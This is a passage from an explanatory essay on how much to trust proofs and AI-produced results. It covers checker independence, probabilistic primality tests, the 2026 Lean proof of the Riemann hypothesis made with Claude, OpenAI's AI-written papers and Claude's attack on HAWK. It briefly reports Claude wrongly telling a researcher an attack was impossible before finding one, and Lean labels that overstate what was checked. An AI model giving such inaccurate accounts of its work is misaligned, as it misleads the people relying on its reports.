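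A proof can also contain many supports, because later steps refer back to the same earlier claims by different routes. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, modelled how a reader's confidence spreads through a network in which each claim is linked to the claims it relies on and the claims that rely on it. A simulated reader starts mildly inclined to believe everything, then keeps revising each belief to fit the beliefs linked to it. Support runs in both directions. For example, a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 from abstract axioms reassures people more about the axioms than about the sum.

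They ran the model on 48 proofs written in Coq and on four texts by people, including Euclid's geometry and Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Even when each link had a 1 in 100 chance of misleading the reader, the reader was more than 99 per cent confident of most of the theorems. For the four-colour theorem, whose network had over 12,000 claims, the reader's confidence was 98.9 per cent. A path between two claims gets weaker as it gets longer, but the number of paths can grow fast enough to make up for this. When it does, confidence spreads quite suddenly through the whole network. Doubt can spread the same way, though clusters of closely connected claims block it.

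The model describes how people come to believe a theorem, not whether they should. Viteri and DeDeo point out that a theorem with a faulty proof may still have many reasonable consequences, which could lead mathematicians to believe it "incorrectly but explosively". Voevodsky's false lemma gained support in much this way for years. Viteri and DeDeo had no collection of invalid proofs to compare with the valid ones, so the 98.9 per cent doesn't estimate how likely the four-colour theorem is to be true. The model does help explain why people who know a proof well feel much surer of it than they would if they compounded the risk of error at each step.

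### What a checker's approval is worth

How much a check should raise someone's confidence depends on how often wrong proofs pass it. The following figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. A checker receives 200 proofs, half of them correct. It passes every correct proof and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, so 120 proofs pass and 100 of those are correct. Someone who knows only that a proof has passed should be 83 per cent confident in it. A second, equally accurate checker, who makes mistakes independently of the first, passes only 4 of the 20 wrong proofs, which raises the figure to 96 per cent. A third such checker raises it to 99 per cent.

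Confidence also depends on how likely the proof was to be correct before anyone checked it. If only one proof in ten is correct, which may be too high an estimate for announced proofs of a famous conjecture, a proof that passes three checks has a 93 per cent chance of being correct. This was a good reason to ask for more checking of de Branges's proof than of a routine paper.

Now suppose that 5 of the 100 wrong proofs contain a mistake that every checker misses. This is a common-cause error, because all the checks fail for the same reason. Each checker still passes 20 wrong proofs in total, so none has become less reliable. But those 5 wrong proofs will pass along with the 100 correct ones however many people check, so confidence can't rise above about 95 per cent.

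| Checkers who have passed the proof | Confidence if their mistakes are independent | Confidence if 5 per cent of wrong proofs fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 96% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 95% |

The two columns agree in the first row, so testing each checker separately would not reveal the problem. People would have to test whether the checkers miss errors in the same proofs. Once three have passed a proof, a similar fourth checker raises confidence by only a fraction of a percentage point. A fourth checker with a different background, who misses just 20 per cent of the mistakes the others all miss, would raise it to almost 99 per cent.

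### Checkers who share a blind spot

Referees who learned the subject from the same teachers are likely to find the same false steps plausible, as members of the Italian school of algebraic geometry did. Mathematicians who work together also influence each other. The twelve referees of the Kepler proof did most of their work in one seminar, so their verdict that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof was weaker evidence than twelve separate verdicts would have been. However, discussion may have helped them notice errors.

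Programs can also share faults. If someone writes a new Lean kernel by adapting the code of an old one, a mistake in the old code may well carry over. A separately written kernel such as nanoda is a better check. But even kernels with no code in common check the same formal statement, so none of them would detect a faulty definition in it.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* describes a corpus of formal results from August 2026 in which the proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements that people needed to audit came to 55.6 kilobytes. That is a small amount of reading, but the statements introduced 218 definitions of their own instead of using ones that the community had already vetted. Checking the proofs with another kernel would increase confidence in them, but it would not help people audit the statements.

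AI reviewers can also miss the same mistakes. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes a system that has a model check a proof twelve times and accepts the proof if at least eight of the answers are "correct". Five checks use the same general prompt, and the other seven use different ones, such as one that tells the model to look for a simple counterexample to every lemma. If each check passed a wrong proof 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a wrong proof would get eight or more votes only about once in 1,700 attempts. But if 5 per cent of wrong proofs contained a mistake that the model never detects, the system would accept at least one wrong proof in 20.

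Varying the prompts probably helps, since a model that overlooks a bad lemma while reading may find the error when told to refute it. But a model that hasn't learned the necessary counterexample won't find it under any prompt, and related models trained on much the same text may not have learned it either. A model from another company, or a human reviewer, is therefore likely to add more than another call to the same model or a related one.

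### Tests that leave a known chance of error

Nobody knows what share of errors every referee in a group would miss. For one mathematical method, a theorem limits how often repeated checks can all fail, but mathematicians still don't accept the results as proofs.

The method tests whether a number n is prime. Trial division, which divides n by every whole number from 2 up to its square root, takes far too long for large numbers. A faster approach uses Fermat's discovery that if n is prime and a is a smaller positive whole number, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves remainder 4, so 15 isn't prime. The number 2 is called a witness that 15 isn't prime, though it doesn't reveal the factors.

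Some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, have very few witnesses of this simple kind. For 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, the only witnesses are numbers that share a factor with it. When all the factors of a Carmichael number are large, nearly every choice of a fails to show that the number is composite. Repeating the test with new choices is then almost useless, because the errors have a common cause in the number itself.

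Gary Miller and Michael Rabin found a stricter test without this weakness. For every composite n, at least three-quarters of the smaller numbers are witnesses against it, so k random picks have at most a 1 in 4ᵏ chance of missing every witness. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against n being prime, then after 20 picks without a witness, the chance that n is composite is less than one in a billion.

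Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, asks why mathematicians refuse to count Rabin's test as establishing that n is prime. People make mistakes in ordinary proofs too, so the reason can't be that mathematicians require certainty. They accept trial division as a proof, even though it needs so many more calculations than Rabin's test that it can easily be less reliable. Trial division also doesn't explain why a number is prime, so they can't be insisting on understanding either. Fallis accepts that an ordinary proof would guarantee the result if nobody made a mistake, while Rabin's test could mislead even a perfect calculator who was unlucky. But he doesn't see why mathematicians should prefer a larger risk of mistakes to a smaller risk of bad luck. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a mailing-list post, he was inclined to say that such results belong in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

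In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Yacin Hamami replies by comparing Rabin's test with a lottery. Most philosophers deny that you can know your ticket has lost just because the odds were against it. Hamami argues that if a random test could give knowledge that n is prime, we could also know propositions like that one. But until the draw was announced, you would be just as confident that your ticket had lost even if it had won, whereas Rabin's test would almost certainly have produced a witness if n had been composite. The comparison may show that "knowledge" is the wrong word for what the test gives, but it doesn't make the result risky to build on.

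Easwaran (2008), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, offers a better explanation of what mathematicians are doing. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering the steps, without trusting the author. Rabin's test isn't transferable. The author can publish the 20 numbers and the calculations, but up to a quarter of the numbers below a composite n may not be witnesses, so a dishonest author could have picked 20 of those. The list is convincing only to someone who believes the author chose it at random. Agreeing on a standard list, perhaps taken from the digits of π, would not always help, because an author who is free to choose n could look for a composite n with no witnesses on the list.

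Cherry-picking can also make other repeated checks unreliable. Suppose an author submits a wrong proof to twenty independent reviewers, each with a 20 per cent chance of passing it. The author has about a 79 per cent chance of getting at least three passes, and can then report only three of them. Readers who thought there had been only three reviews would have an unjustified 99 per cent confidence in the proof.

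Readers can protect themselves by running the test again with their own random numbers. Easwaran says this would reproduce the result, as scientists do with experiments, but would not transfer the author's proof, because the steps would be different. He thinks computer proofs are probably transferable, though they are borderline cases because the reader relies on a machine for most of the steps.

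Easwaran doesn't claim that mathematicians are right to insist on transferability. The requirement keeps the evidence open to everyone and lets later generations look for mistakes, but dropping it might bring much more knowledge. Fallis seems to be right on the narrower question of when to believe a result. Somebody who has rerun Rabin's test has better grounds for believing that n is prime than most readers have for believing a theorem in a journal.

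### Whether an AI mathematician must never be wrong

Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one and might still miss it. He thinks greater accuracy wouldn't solve the problem, since in mathematics "a non-zero error rate creates an unusable tool". He would much rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs.

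Taken literally, the claim would rule out nearly everything mathematicians use. Kontorovich himself allows that the published literature may be less than 99 per cent accurate. No good estimate exists for the literature as a whole, but 11 of the 84 papers in Bergman's reviews, or 13 per cent, stated a false result. Mathematicians still cite journals despite such errors. The claim would rule out formal proofs too, because kernels have had faults and people sometimes misread formal statements.

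He has a stronger argument about how people cope with errors. Readers decide which papers to suspect by noticing whether the author handles awkward cases carefully and whether the result fits with what they know. A hundred papers a day from one system would all look much the same, so readers would have no reason to suspect one more than another. One paper a day would also be false, or 365 a year, and mathematicians usually discover mistakes only when someone tries to use a result.

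This is a good argument against citing unchecked papers from such a system, but it doesn't show that accuracy makes no difference. If a new theorem relies on ten of the papers and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 90 per cent. At 99.999 per cent each, it is 99.99 per cent. An extra check can also supply the missing reason to trust one paper more than another. If the checker from the earlier example passed all 99 correct papers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, 99.8 per cent of the papers that passed would be correct. The error rate a community can tolerate depends on how many uncertain results people combine and how quickly they find the false ones.

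Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that no degree of reliability would be enough for a proof generated by a language model to give properly mathematical justification, and that neither computer verification nor human checking can change this. Their objection is to the kind of justification such proofs give, so someone who accepted it could still be very confident that a theorem was true, as Fallis is that a number is prime once it has passed Rabin's test.

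### Checks that catch different mistakes

Kontorovich prefers to combine a kernel's check of the proof with a human reader's check of the formal statement. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the kernel has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing an invalid proof and the reader has a 1 in 50 chance of approving the wrong statement. Neither check can catch the other's mistakes, so the two risks add up to just over 2 per cent. A second kernel would barely reduce that total, but a second reader who caught half of the first reader's mistakes would cut it to about 1 per cent.

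A single label such as "verified" doesn't show which of these risks remain. *EULER* (2026), which describes a system for mathematical discovery with many AI agents, proposes four separate records for each claim: what programs have checked, whether the formal and informal statements agree, what independent reviewers concluded, and whether the lemmas together prove the claim. The last of these can fail even when every lemma is correct. For example, one lemma may show that a set contains an even number and another that it contains a perfect square. It doesn't follow that the set contains an even perfect square, since the set might be {2, 9}. Even careful reviewers will miss this mistake if each checks only one lemma, so somebody also has to check how the lemmas fit together.

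*From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, by Oliver López-Corona, takes the idea further and treats warrant as something that a whole arrangement of people, programs and libraries can provide. It sets five conditions that such an arrangement must meet for each claim it makes in public:

- people can trace where every part of the result came from;
- at least one identified person can reconstruct the decisive reasoning;
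- the people in charge can diagnose an error and work out how far it spreads;
- they have the power to stop or withdraw the result;
- they answer for it publicly.

López-Corona leaves open whether meeting these conditions makes results more reliable, and for some of them the connection is indirect. Being able to withdraw a theorem helps others learn of a mistake, but it doesn't make the theorem more likely to be true. Being able to trace the parts affects how confident we should be much more directly. Three approvals may come from three people who worked separately or from three runs of one model, and nobody can tell how much they are worth together without knowing which.

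## Accepting a proof that an AI wrote and no one had read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, accompanied by a four-page note but no paper. Nobody had read it, yet by the next afternoon the communities that maintain Lean and its library had certified it as correct. The people who checked the proof published logs of what they ran, so anyone can see which approvals came from separate programs and which were repeats.

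### What the hypothesis states

Primes become rarer among larger numbers, but in a fairly regular way. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts about 78,628. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the formula's error in counting the primes up to x is never much larger than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, this function is the sum

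ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Riemann extended it to every complex number except s = 1, where the sum grows without limit. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. (One of them is about 1/2 + 14.13i.)

Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. Alpöge's release also proves the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Mathematicians often call this the generalized Riemann hypothesis, though the name can also cover wider families of functions.

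### Reasons for doubt on the day

A non-specialist who heard the news had good reason to be sceptical. The number theory and physics archive's *Proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis* lists many earlier attempts, including a 2018 one by the eminent mathematician Michael Atiyah that few people believed. According to Maier, new ones appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge's employer had also gone public the day before, and Hardwig would have allowed a non-specialist not to defer to a witness with such a stake in the outcome.

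No one had read the proof, so no one could defer to its readers. Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. The archive he published contained 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from that day by how well people had digested them, and put this one last.

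Readers could understand more of earlier long proofs. A specialist can survey any one paper in the classification of finite simple groups, and a newcomer can follow the plan of the four-colour proof. Alpöge's note described his plan only in fragments. It traced the argument back to a method Sergei Stepanov had used to prove an analogous hypothesis for certain curves, but few people could have judged from this whether the new argument worked. On 20 November, any good reason to believe the result had to come from running the code.

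### The first day's checks

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, kept a public record of the checks he ran that day, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026). Its times are in UTC.

The code finished compiling at 16:43, with no errors in any of the 175,187 files. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Simon DeDeo, whose work with Duede on formal and written proofs came up earlier, compiled it too.

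Sutherland then had Lean list the axioms behind the five main theorems, and the list contained only the three standard ones. He also compared the project's 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte. The comparison mattered because the proof relies on Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. If somebody had altered that definition in the project's copy, a theorem with the right name could have meant something else.

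The next step was to check that the code proved the right statements. A short "challenge" file contained the five statements without their proofs and imported only Mathlib. The kernel con-leche has a mode that compares such a file with a finished proof, and at 21:19 it confirmed that all five theorems matched. The proof had already passed the same comparison in one run of Lean's comparator tool.

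Meanwhile, several kernels were checking the proof itself. Lean's own kernel had replayed every file by about 18:17. Nanoda accepted the full proof at 19:05, after 28 minutes, and con-leche needed just over three minutes. A fourth kernel, lean4lean, finished at about 21:55. Five files had hit its step limit, and they passed once Sutherland raised it. No kernel rejected any part of the proof, but older copies of con-leche and its translation con-ron gave no result because they didn't support one kind of definition that the proof uses.

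Having several kernels mattered more than usual here. Maier reports that some of the code skips the checks in Lean's front end, as the false Collatz disproof did in July, so the kernel is the only safeguard.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo, which also used Claude Code and finished without errors on 21 November. Claude had written both the proof and con-leche. If people had only Claude's own summaries, all these approvals would have an obvious common cause. But the logs include the output of nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately, and digital fingerprints of the files, so that others can confirm they are checking the same proof.

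Sutherland's page explains how to repeat the check. You download a 7.7-gigabyte file, unpack it to about 62 gigabytes, and run con-leche on a machine with 50 gigabytes of memory. The check takes under four minutes with 64 processor threads and requires no number theory. A programmer who rented a large computer that evening could have had nearly all the evidence for the Riemann hypothesis that any number theorist had. The number theorist's main advantage was being able to judge whether the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis.

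### The certificate of 21 November

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared at 13:55 the next day. Its signatories express "full confidence" in the proof and "hereby certify" that both the statement and the proof are correct. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed it.

The certificate answers the four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement, and several kernels had accepted the export. The export is inert data, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with the kernels.

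The certificate names only the Riemann hypothesis, although the logs cover all five theorems. So anyone who wanted to use the result for Dirichlet L-functions that afternoon had to rely on individual checkers such as Rubinstein, whose site explains why each formal statement means what it should.

The certificate also lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, runs of that kernel on the full export had not produced a result, and that Buzzard was waiting for the complete comparator run. Perhaps someone else's run had finished, or the certificate referred to the replay of the compiled files, which Lean's kernel had accepted on the first day. The discrepancy should have made little difference to people's confidence, since other kernels had accepted the export, but a certificate that others will cite should match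 the logs exactly.

Buzzard's caution had very little downside. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines of code. Rubinstein's full comparator run on it took five hours, and all six kernels accepted it. The rewrite gives extra protection against a trick hidden somewhere in the original 17 million lines, because the trick would have had to survive the removal of more than 99 per cent of them. But it was derived from the original, so it is less independent than a proof by a new approach would be.

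### A statement that others had already written

Mathlib's definition takes a few lines. It states that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The current version of the statement explicitly excludes s = 1, where mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined. A function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib's zeta function has a value at 1 that nobody deliberately chose. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* recounts that Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement depended on this value. If the value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a non-trivial zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false because of an arbitrary value. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, so the early version did not have this problem.

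This slip could have let someone "disprove" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines of valid Lean, though it could not have led anyone to accept a bad proof of the hypothesis, because the formal statement was false and a false statement has no proof. It also shows that specialists can miss a detail in a very short definition, even when they have years to notice it and no claimed proof to approve.

An author who writes both the statement and the proof can choose a statement that is too weak, as Karazoupis did with Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose that one in 100 claimed proofs of the hypothesis is right, and that each of the 99 wrong ones comes with valid code for a weaker statement. A reader who overlooks such a substitution one time in 50 would approve about two of the wrong proofs and the right one, so an approved proof would have only a one in three chance of being right. These figures are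 invented, and they are pessimistic because most wrong proofs would never compile. But they show that a perfect kernel doesn't help much if the claim is unlikely to begin with and the statement is open to doubt. Alpöge proved a statement that other people had written and vetted long before, so he could not choose a convenient one.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* calls the people who wrote Mathlib's definition the effective referees of the theorem, though they couldn't have known it. This describes half of a referee's job well. The other half, checking that the new proof establishes the theorem as stated, couldn't be done until the proof existed.

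There was soon a way to avoid relying on Mathlib's zeta function. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the following inequality holds for every whole number n above 5,040:

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and e^γ is about 1.781. When n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the right-hand side is about 39,878. Somebody had already formalized the link between the inequality and the hypothesis. According to Maier, volunteers combined this with Alpöge's proof to get a formal proof of Robin's inequality, which passed a full comparator run within two days. A reader can judge the statement of the inequality knowing only about divisors and logarithms. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were badly wrong, it would be a remarkable coincidence for this inequality to follow from it.

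### What the certifiers knew

The certifiers knew that a formal proof of Mathlib's statement existed. They had watched programs check it, or had read reports from people they could name. Besides trusting what every Lean user trusts, they relied on their colleagues to report honestly. They had examined the definitions themselves, or relied on people who had.

In Hardwig's example of Dev's theorem, somebody knew the proof of each lemma, but on 21 November nobody knew the proofs of most of the 819,000 lemmas in Alpöge's archive. Hardwig's chain of deference still ended with people who had evidence, but they had evidence only that a proof existed and was valid, and did not know why the theorem is true. With the four-colour theorem, people relied on this kind of evidence only for the steps that the computer carried out, but here they relied on it for almost the whole argument.

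That is enough for acceptance. Number theorists who want to drop the words "if the Riemann hypothesis holds" from their papers can do so once they know that it holds, even if they don't know why. A non-specialist who heard only the announcement should have suspended judgement. By that evening, someone who had read Sutherland's log could rationally believe the result, because separately written kernels had accepted the proof and a program had matched it to a statement that experts had vetted. Accepting it became reasonable the next day, when dozens of people had repeated the compilation and the certificate had appeared. By then, Alpöge's reputation and Anthropic's interests no longer mattered much, though they may have affected how quickly people checked. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* raises the question of whether dozens of people would have repeated the compilation so quickly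 if an unknown author had posted the same files.

### A human proof from the same day

A second attempt at the generalized hypothesis became public on 20 November. Alessandro Masullo had worked on it for about twelve years, starting as a graduate student under Brian Conrad at Stanford. His draft ran to 940 pages and was entirely human work. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted it under the title *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil 2026) and explained that Conrad had been reading it closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing and show it to more experts, but after Alpöge's announcement it seemed best to release the draft as it stood.

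Torres notes that Vakil added an update about eight hours later. Several people had written to report problems they had found with the help of various AI models. *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, gives details from a summary by the mathematician John Baez. One key calculation might be wrong, and one inference did not hold. The part that should have derived the final conclusion contained only placeholder text, and the central theorem's statement and proof were still missing. Masullo said the paper was not fit to submit or circulate and that he had known it contained many mistakes. Conrad said it was undergoing major revision.

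Vakil was a good witness by Hardwig's standards. He named the person who had read the draft, admitted that he was relying on that person's judgement, and wrote "I really hope it works". This gave outsiders good reason to think the draft was worth reading, but not to accept its conclusion. Even Conrad's favourable verdict covered only what had been written so far. Nobody could have checked the whole proof, because the end was missing, and Lean would have flagged the missing theorem immediately.

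The criticism came strikingly fast. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the mistake in Kempe's short proof, and Scholze and Stix reported the gap in Mochizuki's papers after six. An AI model's objection is also easier to use than its approval, because it identifies a particular step for a person to check, which approval of 940 pages would not have done. A person still has to check that step, because reviewers can be mistaken when they report an error.

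### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results that an internal model had found. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote formal proofs of the main results in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is the most detailed human review so far of mathematics by AI. It examines 18 reports on the ten chapters and finds no confirmed, serious error in any main result. It also includes an objection that was withdrawn.

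| Chapter | Reports | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A limit on sphere-packing bounds | 2 | A separate calculation gave the same constant, about 0.6044, but nobody rederived every estimate |
| 2. Codes and packings | 2 | No error, though some parts need a specialist |
| 3. A non-sofic group | 2 | No error, though the nested parameters need careful matching |
| 4. Connes's rigidity conjecture | 1 | A sound main construction with some problems of notation |
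| 5. Lower bounds for the permanent | 3 | Favourable on the proofs, but the text should separate new ideas from old methods |
| 6. Quantum parallel repetition | 1 | One objection, which the reviewers withdrew |
| 7. The closest-vector problem | 2 | A coherent argument with some abbreviated calculations |
| 8. Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | No confirmed error, but one reviewer could not fully verify the analysis |
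| 9. A recursive colouring | 1 | A consistent construction |
| 10. Two further theorems | 2 | No error, but one "direct" calculation needs writing out |

The objection to chapter 6 concerned a condition on the average probability that certain events fail. Mathematicians write the failure of an event W as W with a bar over it. The reviewers were using text that a program had extracted from the PDF, and the program had dropped the bar. The condition therefore seemed to be about success, which would have been a real mistake, and the reviewers could have constructed a counterexample. They withdrew the objection when they looked at the typeset page. Their reasoning was sound, but it was about a formula that wasn't in the paper. If several reviewers had used the same extracted text, they might all have made the same mistaken objection.

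Chapter 8 is more debatable. One reviewer recommended minor revisions. The other wanted major ones, because the manuscript compressed several steps in the analysis too much for the reviewer to check them independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as incomplete verification and refuse to average the two opinions. That seems right for the manuscript. But Lean has checked a proof of the theorem, so if the formal statement is right, a gap in the written analysis is no reason to doubt the inequality.

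Sienicki and Sienicki admit that they are not independent of the reviews, since they organised the project and wrote some of the material themselves. Nor do 18 reports mean 18 separate reviewers. Later papers by other people provide a different sort of evidence:

- Fournier-Facio, and then Kun and Thom, used the ideas of chapter 3 to construct more non-sofic groups, which are groups that finite permutations cannot approximate in a certain sense. To do this they had to engage with how the construction works.
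- Zhou independently found two different groups that give rise to the same operator algebra, which is enough to refute Connes's conjecture. OpenAI's theorem provides infinitely many such groups, and Zhou's work doesn't confirm that stronger claim.
- Song proved a stronger version of chapter 7. The problem is to find the point of a regular grid in n dimensions that is closest to a given target. OpenAI showed that it is hard even to get within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest distance, and Song raised this to nearly n^(1/8). In a million dimensions, these are factors of about 1.04 and 5.6. Anything that is hard with the larger tolerance is also hard with the smaller one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, provided both state the problem in the same way.
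- Liu settled when the inequality of chapter 8 becomes an equality. This builds on the inequality without verifying it.

Zhou and Liu both used AI models, including one of OpenAI's, so their work is independent of OpenAI's project but not of its technology.

On 1 August a non-specialist had OpenAI's word and formal proofs that anyone could run, which was enough to believe that the results were probably right. The false Collatz disproof had appeared only a week before, so it was reasonable to wait for an outsider to compile the code, try a second kernel and read the ten formal statements. OpenAI could not rely on one short, famous definition for all ten, as Alpöge later could. Accepting each result became reasonable once someone outside the company had checked what its formal statement meant. The most useful reports for this are those that compared the statements with the manuscripts.

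### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more papers at once. Buzzard writes in the Xena Project post that about 45 per cent came with some Lean code, for 290 theorems in all. The papers with code include the 38 or so, mentioned earlier, whose code does not state the main theorem.

Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. But the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself, but someone who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have concluded that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

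For the other 250 or so theorems, the code does state the main result. But Buzzard pointed out in mid-November that for many of them nobody had yet worked through all four questions, though he had no reason to expect a failure. The remaining work is modest, since for most of these papers someone who knows the subject and Lean has to read a statement, and someone with a computer has to run comparator. A non-specialist could rationally accept a paper's main theorem once named people reported doing both.

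Papers without code are in a much weaker position. OpenAI withdrew three of the roughly 400 because of a sign error. That is less than 1 per cent, but it includes only the mistakes that people had found by then. Manuscripts from the same model can share a mistake, as these three did, so a reader can't treat several that agree as independent evidence.

Mathematicians also complained about the writing. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) accuses OpenAI of spreading 372 results over 719 PDFs, failing to credit earlier ideas properly and leaving in errors serious enough for retraction. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) calls the papers hard to understand and invites volunteers to improve them. These complaints would have little bearing on whether to believe a theorem that Lean had checked, but they matter a great deal for the other papers, because reading the text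 is the only way to check the proof. On the day of release, a non-specialist had only OpenAI's word as a reason to accept any of these proofs, and the worse a paper's writing is, the longer it will take for someone to give them a better reason.

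## Relying on AI findings that no proof checker can settle

When one of OpenAI's papers has no Lean code, anyone who doubts it has to read the argument or wait for someone else to. Many other AI findings also lack a formal proof, and some could never have one because they are about mice or proteins. People can still check a good number of these findings without trusting the AI.

### What people can check for themselves

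Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If an AI system reports two factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, discuss another example, cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to zero (counting multiples of 3 as zero). For points with eight coordinates, the largest known cap set had 496 points. Researchers then used a language model to write programs that construct cap sets, and one of them produced a set of 512 points.

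A computer can check this set by taking each pair of points and working out the one point that would complete a forbidden triple. The set is a cap set if it contains none of these completing points. There are 512 × 511 ÷ 2 = 130,816 pairs, so the check takes a moment, and nobody needs to know how the model came up with the program.

The check shows that a cap set of 512 points exists, but not that it is the largest. An AI system's report that something doesn't exist is usually much harder to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a researcher asking Claude to improve the known attacks on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Claude at first replied that this was impossible, and that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". After some encouragement, it found a better attack. The first reply was wrong, and the only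 evidence anyone could have examined for it was an unsuccessful search.

Some findings fall between these extremes, and people can check them with more work. If an AI system has analysed some data, others can rerun its code to see whether it produces the reported numbers, though it may still be the wrong analysis for the question. If the finding comes from an experiment, they can repeat the experiment, which may take months. But sometimes an AI system offers only a judgement, such as that a cipher is secure or that a drug is worth testing, and the main reason to believe it is that the system has usually been right before.

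### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature scheme gives each user a secret key for signing messages and a public key that others use to check the signatures. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that even quantum computers couldn't forge. Its designers included researchers in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published an attack on it on 28 July 2026. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

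HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether this could be done. One copy of Claude dismissed the idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to make it work. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack reduces the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

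In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains why an attack like this is easy to verify. A doubter can generate a new key pair and give the attacking program only the public key. If the program produces a valid signature on a message the doubter has chosen, the attack works. The doubter doesn't need to understand lattice theory or trust Claude or Anthropic.

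But HAWK-256 is a weak version that the designers provided as a challenge. The versions meant for real use are still far too strong for anyone to run the attack on them, so the claim that it halves their strength too depends on a mathematical argument that somebody had to read. Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked them for helping to verify the result but, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, did not say whether they had reviewed the proof, run the code or done both. The Hacker News also could not find an independent reproduction. Later on 29 July, the designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the sub-problems an attacker has to solve, and withdrew HAWK.

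The HAWK designers' confirmation was unusually good testimony. Anthropic had a stake in its result, but the designers would have benefited from finding a mistake in the attack, and they knew the scheme better than anyone. An outsider could rationally believe that HAWK-256 was broken once somebody they trusted had run the code, and could believe the claim about the full-size versions once the designers had confirmed it.

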